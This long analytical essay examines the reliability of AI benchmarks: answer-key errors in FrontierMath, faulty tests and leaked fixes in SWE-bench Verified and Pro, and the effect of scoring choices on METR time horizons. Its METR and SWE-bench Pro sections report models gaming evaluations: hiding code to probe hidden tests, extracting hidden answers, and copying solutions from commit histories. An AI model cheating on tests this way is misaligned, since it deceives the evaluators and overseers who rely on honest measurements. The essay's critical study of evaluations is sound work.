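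There is good evidence that the models differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an unrelated set of reasoning puzzles, had tested the December version of o3. *Nobody's Perfect*, a report on the discrepancy, quotes the foundation's conclusion that "all released o3 compute tiers are smaller than the version we [benchmarked]". The released model also did significantly worse on the foundation's puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness.

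The amount of computation probably mattered too. Glazer had transcripts of o3-mini's reasoning from its high-scoring run, and they were extremely long. The model often used the extra length to challenge its earlier reasoning, catch mistakes and backtrack. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Suppose that the larger set kept all of the earlier 180 problems, that all 29 solved problems were among them, and that o3 would also have solved ten more that Epoch had since published as samples. Even then, its score on the earlier set would have been 39 out of 180, or about 22%.

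The drop from 25% to 10% is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. A model that had memorised them would need less computation to reproduce them, and the released version could probably still reproduce many. OpenAI's low and high figures would then have been closer together. Access to the problems could still have raised both figures. Testing this requires comparing results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on problems whose solutions it lacks.

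### The holdout comparison

Epoch later published that comparison for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. By then OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 scored problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. It could read the other 53 questions in the lower tiers but had not seen the remaining 20 in Tier 4 at all. These are the results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

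| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In the lower tiers, the score was ten points higher on the problems OpenAI has, as a critic would predict. In Tier 4 it was lower on those problems, with 7 of 28 solved compared with 11 of the other 20. Epoch reported that neither gap was statistically significant. The ten-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage on the problems OpenAI has to an advantage of about 25 points. If access made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the one in Tier 4 would occur about 7% of the time.

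The comparison therefore rules out a very large benefit from access but not a moderate one. It also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. Models from other companies could help test that assumption, since those companies have no access to either group. If Claude and Gemini also scored ten points lower on the held-out problems in the lower tiers, the likely reason would be that those problems are harder.

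None of this settles what happened with o3 in December 2024. The best evidence would be a run of that exact model, with the same harness and compute, on the finished holdout. In March 2025 a mathematician who had contributed problems to FrontierMath wrote, in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that no holdout results seemed to be public. A newer model's success on held-out problems a year later is only indirect evidence about o3.

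### Errors in 42% of the problems

Outsiders had an early hint that the answer key needed checking. In March 2025 the LessWrong essayist noticed that the first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. The error took five minutes to spot, but the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had told Epoch. The mathematician who wrote the problem thanked the essayist and corrected the formula, adding that models seemed to have understood the intended question.

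In January 2026 Epoch reported faults in two of the Tier 4 problems. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% in the tier. Epoch also found an error in another public sample problem, which several models had solved correctly as written, but the answer key was for the problem its author had intended.

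On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that a full AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said that it believed most of the flags were valid and that people would check them before it released new scores.

The corrected benchmark came out on 12 June, and the final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the figures:

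| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That makes 147 faulty problems out of 350, or 42%. In Tier 4 alone it was 19 out of 50, or 38%.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same. This is the expected result of correcting a faulty answer key, which usually marks correct answers as wrong for every model. The errors could have lowered scores substantially. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, where only 57% of the problems were sound. If it earned no credit on the faulty problems, it solved almost nine out of ten of the sound ones.

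The errors also change the meaning of an earlier finding. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which Epoch published in October 2025, estimated how many problems models could solve given many attempts. At that point models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. The revision later showed that about 58% of the whole benchmark was free of errors. The solved problems were not necessarily the error-free ones, because a model may guess what a badly written question was meant to ask. Still, errors in the test probably explain much of the apparent limit on the models, and more attempts could not have revealed this.

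### From about 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds this to 98% and describes it as saturating the benchmark. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch also considered the tier saturated, after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

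These two scores come from different tests. The first was on 48 problems, more than a third of them faulty. The second was on 41, because two of the 43 in the corrected set are public samples, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. Even a perfect mathematician would have scored only around 60% on the original set, because scoring higher required repeating the answer key's mistakes.

A score of 5% on 48 problems is two or three correct answers. If those were all on the roughly 30 sound problems, the July 2025 model solved about 8% of them. Scores on sound problems therefore rose from perhaps 8% to nearly 98%. The correction affected how high a model could score in 2026 far more than it affected the starting scores.

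The conditions of the test also changed. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on each problem tenfold, to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), because models were increasingly running out. For some runs in 2025, Epoch typed the problems by hand into the companies' web apps, which could search the web. GPT-5 Pro, tested this way, set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. Epoch allows such help, and a human researcher would use it too, but it makes the problem easier than its author intended.

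OpenAI also has access to some of the solutions, which other developers don't, but this cannot explain much of Astra's score if Epoch has continued to keep its held-out problems from OpenAI. Epoch was holding out 20 of the original Tier 4 problems. Even if all seven of the problems it removed came from that group, 13 would remain, and a model that missed only one problem in the tier must have solved at least 12 of them.

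Anthropic's results are more reassuring because Anthropic has no access to any of the private problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the rankings when the corrected version came out, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that it scored 88% on Tier 4. Most of the rise since July 2025 must therefore reflect better models and more generous test conditions, even if owning the problems helped OpenAI.

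### Whether the correction should raise trust in Epoch

The revision gives some reason to trust Epoch less. It had described the problems as vetted by experts, and for a year and a half it published scores from a test in which two out of five problems were faulty. The margins of two or three percentage points on scores in the lower tiers covered noise but not errors in the answer key, which were far larger. Secrecy kept the problems out of training data, but it also meant few people could find the mistakes. Readers had also relied on assurances about the funding that turned out to be incomplete.

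The best counterargument is that Epoch found most of the errors itself and could have corrected them quietly. Instead, it posted a warning a month before the new version was ready, published how many problems it had corrected and removed, and left the old version online. The correction also didn't favour OpenAI, which paid for the test, since every company's scores rose and a competitor scored highest.

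An AI-assisted review is probably best at finding errors where a strong model disagrees with the answer key, which are the ones that lower models' scores. It may be worse at finding errors where the model and the key give the same wrong answer. Human checking should catch some of these, but if any remain, the corrected scores are slightly too high.

The correction should raise trust in Epoch's willingness to report its own mistakes, but lower trust in the first scores from any new test with a hidden answer key, including Epoch's. The funding affair calls for a separate judgement, because Epoch disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access only after outsiders had complained. Its disclosures have since improved. On the results page for the old version, Epoch discloses that xAI paid it to test Grok 4, and that it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. In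 its post on GPT-5.4, Epoch states exactly how many problems and solutions OpenAI could see.

Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark has no answer key for a sponsor to see in advance, because nobody had solved its problems when it was made. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

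## Faulty graders and leaked answers in SWE-bench

A bug fix is harder for a computer to check than a proof in Lean. Most bugs have many possible fixes, and the person who reported the bug may not have said exactly what they wanted. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of AI models' programming ability, grades a model's fix by running tests that the software's developers wrote to check their own fix. These tests sometimes reject correct fixes or accept ones that don't solve the problem. The developers' fixes are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

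### How a merged fix becomes a test item

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user opens an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. Someone then proposes a code change, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch and merge it if they approve it. Contributors often add unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the software's behaviour.

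The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

A model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The codebases average 438,000 lines. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

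A developer writes a test to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. SWE-bench's weak point is that it then uses that test to judge every other fix anyone might write, a use the developer never had in mind.

### What the Verified subset added

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously, which it treated as a safety risk, so a benchmark that underestimated the models' abilities was a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported issue was that one function ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the software to print a warning about that setting in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion that the model could not see.

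OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left about 540. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified.

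GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The remaining problems were easier on average, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the problems.

A correct patch can also fail because the software needed to run the tests is set up incorrectly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute omits 16 of the 500 problems for such reasons, with a negligible effect on scores.

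### How grading errors change a score

Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share $a$ of the problems. The grader wrongly rejects a share $r$ of correct patches and wrongly accepts a share $w$ of incorrect ones. The model's score is then

$$S=a(1-r)+(1-a)w$$

With invented error rates of $r=10\%$ and $w=30\%$, the scores look like this:

| Problems truly solved | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches accepted | Score |
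|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

Wrongful acceptance mainly inflates the scores of weak models, because they submit more incorrect patches, while wrongful rejection mainly lowers the scores of strong ones. Here, no model could score above 90% even if all its patches were correct. A real improvement from 20% to 90% appears as a gain of 42 points instead of 70. The two errors can also cancel out, so a score may be about right even when the grader has misjudged many patches.

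Nothing inherently limits how often a grader can accept wrong answers. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) reported that an automated agent could get near-perfect scores on most of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any task.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

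The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test loads a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that names the function something else fails immediately. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The model receives the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

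In its summary, OpenAI said that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown directly supports that claim for 75 of those 82 problems and doesn't explain the other seven, but this makes little difference to the overall picture.

OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing. Such problems are more likely to have unfair tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed.

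The true share could be higher than 16%, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Their tests accept at least one patch, since o3 passed them reliably, but they may also accept incorrect patches. An audit that starts from a model's failures will not find tests that are too lenient.

All 82 problems had also passed the screening in 2024, when none of three developers found a serious fault. Those developers may have missed a lot, or the later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. A requirement for a particular function name is easy to overlook until a correct patch fails because of it.

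### How a model can pass an unfair test

If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, so a score near 100% would need an explanation. OpenAI also noticed in its own results that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, which needs an explanation too.

One explanation is that the model had memorized the answer. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This information could have come from Django's release notes rather than from SWE-bench, and a human expert on Django might know it too, but the problem was supposed to withhold it.

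Another explanation is that a faulty test may reject only some correct patches. For example, the pylint test that requires `get_annotation` also loads a function named `get_visibility` from the same file. A model that follows the project's naming habits could guess the right name without having seen the answer. OpenAI audited every problem that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 problems occasionally. The reviewers may also have misjudged some of the problems as nearly impossible.

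To look for memorised answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems.

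The published examples vary in strength as evidence of leaked answers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query the database when the username is missing, and it answered with a line of code that returns early if the username or password is missing. Many programmers could have written that line from the hint alone. Claude recalled a comment and several lines of code that the fix had removed, but those lines were in the old version of the software, which the model gets during the test anyway. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence because the model described the bug and gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames from little more than the problem's identification number.

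OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities" and increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The evidence for dropping the benchmark is stronger than the evidence that exposure drove the gains. OpenAI published examples of contamination but didn't count the affected problems, so outsiders can't tell how much memorization raised scores. Faulty tests also limit the score a model can reach, and that limit alone could explain most of the slowdown.

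The faults make a high score hard to interpret, because two models with the same score could have solved different shares of the fair problems. A model that scores 80.9% and gets no credit on the 82 faulty problems has solved about 97% of the others. If it instead passed 31 of the faulty ones, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, it has solved only 89% of the others.

Scores on a public benchmark can be inflated even without memorization. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark with newer problems, points out that developers often tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench. They may also run a model several times and keep the best attempt. In 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness.

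### What maintainers would merge

OpenAI's audit mostly covered correct work that the grader rejects. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied work that the grader wrongly accepts (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review patches on GitHub as if deciding whether to merge them. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated grader had passed 265 of these patches. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a model or a person had written each patch.

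Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 points below the grader's. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

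The 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Moving the baseline up or down by two standard errors would still leave a gap of between 16 and 30 points. METR also saw weak signs that the gap was growing over time, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that had set records.

Maintainers may reject a patch that correctly fixes the bug. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and those are real grading errors. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Each model also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR said it was not claiming that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The result is strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model "can resolve 60% of real issues", but it does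 not show what share of passing patches are incorrect.

METR also checked 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one of those problems. This result can be consistent with the 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected a patch good enough to merge. Many of the rejected patches were presumably wrong or badly written. The sample is also small, so the true share of problems with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as about 19%.

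### SWE-bench Pro and the rise to 80.3%

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects. The original fixes average 107 lines of code across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in SWE-bench.

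Scale published 731 of the problems and kept 858 as a held-out set. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups. For the public problems, Scale chose projects with licences that require anyone who redistributes modified code to share it on the same terms. It expected the licences to discourage developers from training on the code, although developers can still copy it.

To make the tests fairer, Scale's staff added a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests use. GPT-5 scored 25.9% with these additions and 8.4% without them. Some of the difference must come from the extra guidance, but Deng and colleagues attribute the difference largely to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. They concede that a correct solution may still fail the tests.

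Scores on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The lower figure was GPT-5's score at its medium setting, in runs that Scale limited to 50 turns and $2 per problem. Scale later allowed 250 turns with no cost limit, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard shows what happened to models it had already tested:

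| | 50 turns and $2 | 250 turns, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 25.9% | 36.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 25 points without any change to the model. A later version of Scale's paper gives GPT-5 41.8%, which makes its gain larger too. The 80.3% score probably also came from a different harness. Wombatech, a secondary source, attributes it to Claude Fable 5 running on Anthropic's own harness. A fair share of the 57-point rise may therefore reflect test conditions.

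Scores on the private problems offer some evidence of real progress, since the code for those problems was never public. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on them, 17.8%, compared with its 22.7% on the public problems. Wombatech reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 47.1% on the private problems, 4.8 points below its public score. If that is right, memorised fixes can't account for most of the improvement up to that model, although a larger budget may account for some of it.

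### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI had recommended Pro after finding less contamination in it than in Verified. It audited Pro's tests in the same way only after making that recommendation. An automated filter used the problem descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public problems. OpenAI's coding agents then investigated the flagged problems, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process classified 200 problems as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

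OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included overly strict tests, lenient tests that accepted incomplete fixes, and descriptions that left out requirements or misled the model. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

A model that scores 80.3% has solved 587 problems. By the engineers' count, 180 problems had faults other than lenient tests, so a model that failed all of those could have solved at most 551. This one must therefore have passed at least 36 of them, or at least 26 by the agents' count. Guesswork and memory could again explain this, but so could looking up the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because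 some models copied the solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. The engineers reviewed only problems that the filter had flagged, so any faults among the other 445 went uncounted. They also knew these problems were suspected of being faulty, which may have made them more likely to find faults. Mixing in unflagged problems without telling the engineers would have shown how often they call a sound problem broken.

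### An auditor that is also a contestant

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that the July audit came out the same week as OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Wombatech is right about the 80.3%, the audit also cast doubt on a competitor's record. Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply.

That is a reason to check the audit, but not to dismiss it. OpenAI had helped create Verified and had publicly recommended Pro less than five months earlier, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. Overly strict tests lower every company's scores, so removing them would raise OpenAI's scores along with its competitors'. Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro for its own reasons before OpenAI withdrew its support.

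The specific examples deserve the most trust, because anyone can read the public problems and run their tests. The claim that about 30% of the problems are broken depends more on OpenAI's judgement, particularly about how much a competent programmer should be able to infer from a vague description. OpenAI's two reviews differed by 49 problems on that question. Engineers with no stake in the ranking could repeat the review on a random sample of 100 problems, which would estimate the share of broken ones to within about nine percentage points.

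## How scoring choices move METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 results

A SWE-bench score gives the share of bugs a model fixed, but not how big a job the model can handle. METR, the non-profit that asked maintainers to review SWE-bench patches, tries to measure that with a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then, at about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

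Investors now study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Yet METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, depending on the harness.

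### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

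METR next uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a harness for the model. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that programs and reviewers also look for runs where the model cheated, and that the whole process takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The chance that a model completes a task of length $t$ is

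$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. When $t=h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. This is close to the formula behind the Arena's ratings, with a task in place of the rival model. The difference is that METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance, using the human time.

The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability $p$ is

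$$t_p=h\cdot 2^{-\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)/\beta}$$

On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points give $\beta\approx 0.4$, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third:

| Length of task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
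| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

METR's curve of success rate against task length is very shallow, so near the middle, a change of ten percentage points in the success rate doubles or halves the time horizon, whether the change comes from a better model, a broken test or a rule about cheating.

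The shallow curve also makes high reliability hard to measure. Extrapolating it to 99% reliability would put Opus 4.5's horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

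### Few long tasks

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more.

Running each long task six times adds little information, since a model often gets the same result every time. If the evidence for a 16-hour horizon came from five tasks alone, the success rate would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, that would change the horizon estimate by a factor of about five in either direction. The shorter tasks narrow this range, but only if the logistic curve still holds at lengths where METR has little data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values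 above 16 hours are unreliable.

Time horizons below 16 hours can be very uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The choice of tasks also affects time horizons. In METR's January table, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although neither model had changed.

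In March 2026, METR lowered many of its values after correcting a mistake in its use of regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large coefficients when fitting a curve. METR (2026) reported in a post on its modelling assumptions that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Too large a penalty makes the fitted curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the horizon is overestimated. On a curve like Opus 4.5's, a 20% cut in the horizon corresponds to only about three percentage points of success.

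METR also doesn't publish time horizons for every public model. It waits until it has an estimate it is confident in, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without one. Limited staff time may explain those three omissions, but this rule will tend to leave out the models that are hardest to measure, which are often the newest and strongest.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

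METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

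METR normally counts these runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon with the runs discarded, and with the runs counted as successes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of about 20 hours. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. The third column gives the 50% horizon that those attempts would imply on a curve as steep as Opus 4.5's, and the last gives METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

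| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 4 of 6 | 65 hours | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 | 214 hours | over 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

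Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what a user would get, because an answer obtained by cheating is of no use to someone who needs the work done. It may underestimate what the model could do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The 11.3-hour estimate isn't a strict minimum, though, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

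Discarding the runs can raise the score, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do, and discarding those runs removes failures. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test, a skill that matters for safety but is not the ability to do 270 hours of software engineering.

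The best remedy would be to fix the loopholes and rerun those tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might lower the rate. Even then, some cheating would probably remain.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This was a reasonable way to judge the model's risks, but GPT-5.6 Sol can't serve as evidence that the trend is continuing, because METR used the trend to interpret the result.

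The same problem had come up earlier with GPT-5.4, on a smaller scale. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's results for that model as 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. Allowing cheating raised GPT-5.4's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days

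To estimate how fast horizons are growing, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends on where the line starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to get from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 24 months |
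| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 16 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 11 months |

These figures come from METR's work in January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation mistake. The correction makes little difference here because, at 89 days per doubling, horizons doubled about eight times in the two years from the start of 2024, and cutting the latest values by 20% removes about a third of one doubling.

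Each of the three figures can be correct for its own period, because a line that starts later will be steeper if progress sped up. The risk is that someone picks the start date after looking at the data, but Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested in March 2025 that growth might have accelerated in 2024, and later models fitted this. The 196-day figure covers the longest period but combines two suites, because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new one. Forecasters who extend METR's trend have to choose among these rates, and the choice can shift their dates by a year or more.

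Errors in the listed human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR lists, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose a task that METR lists as taking 100 times as long as another actually takes 40 times as long. If this pattern held along the whole scale, a doubling time of 131 days would become about 164 days.

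*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

This is good evidence that random timing errors did not create the trend. But as ErnestScribbler acknowledges, METR could have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The listed times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. The times for the 26 long tasks that were not measured could also contain an error that grows with task length, in either direction.

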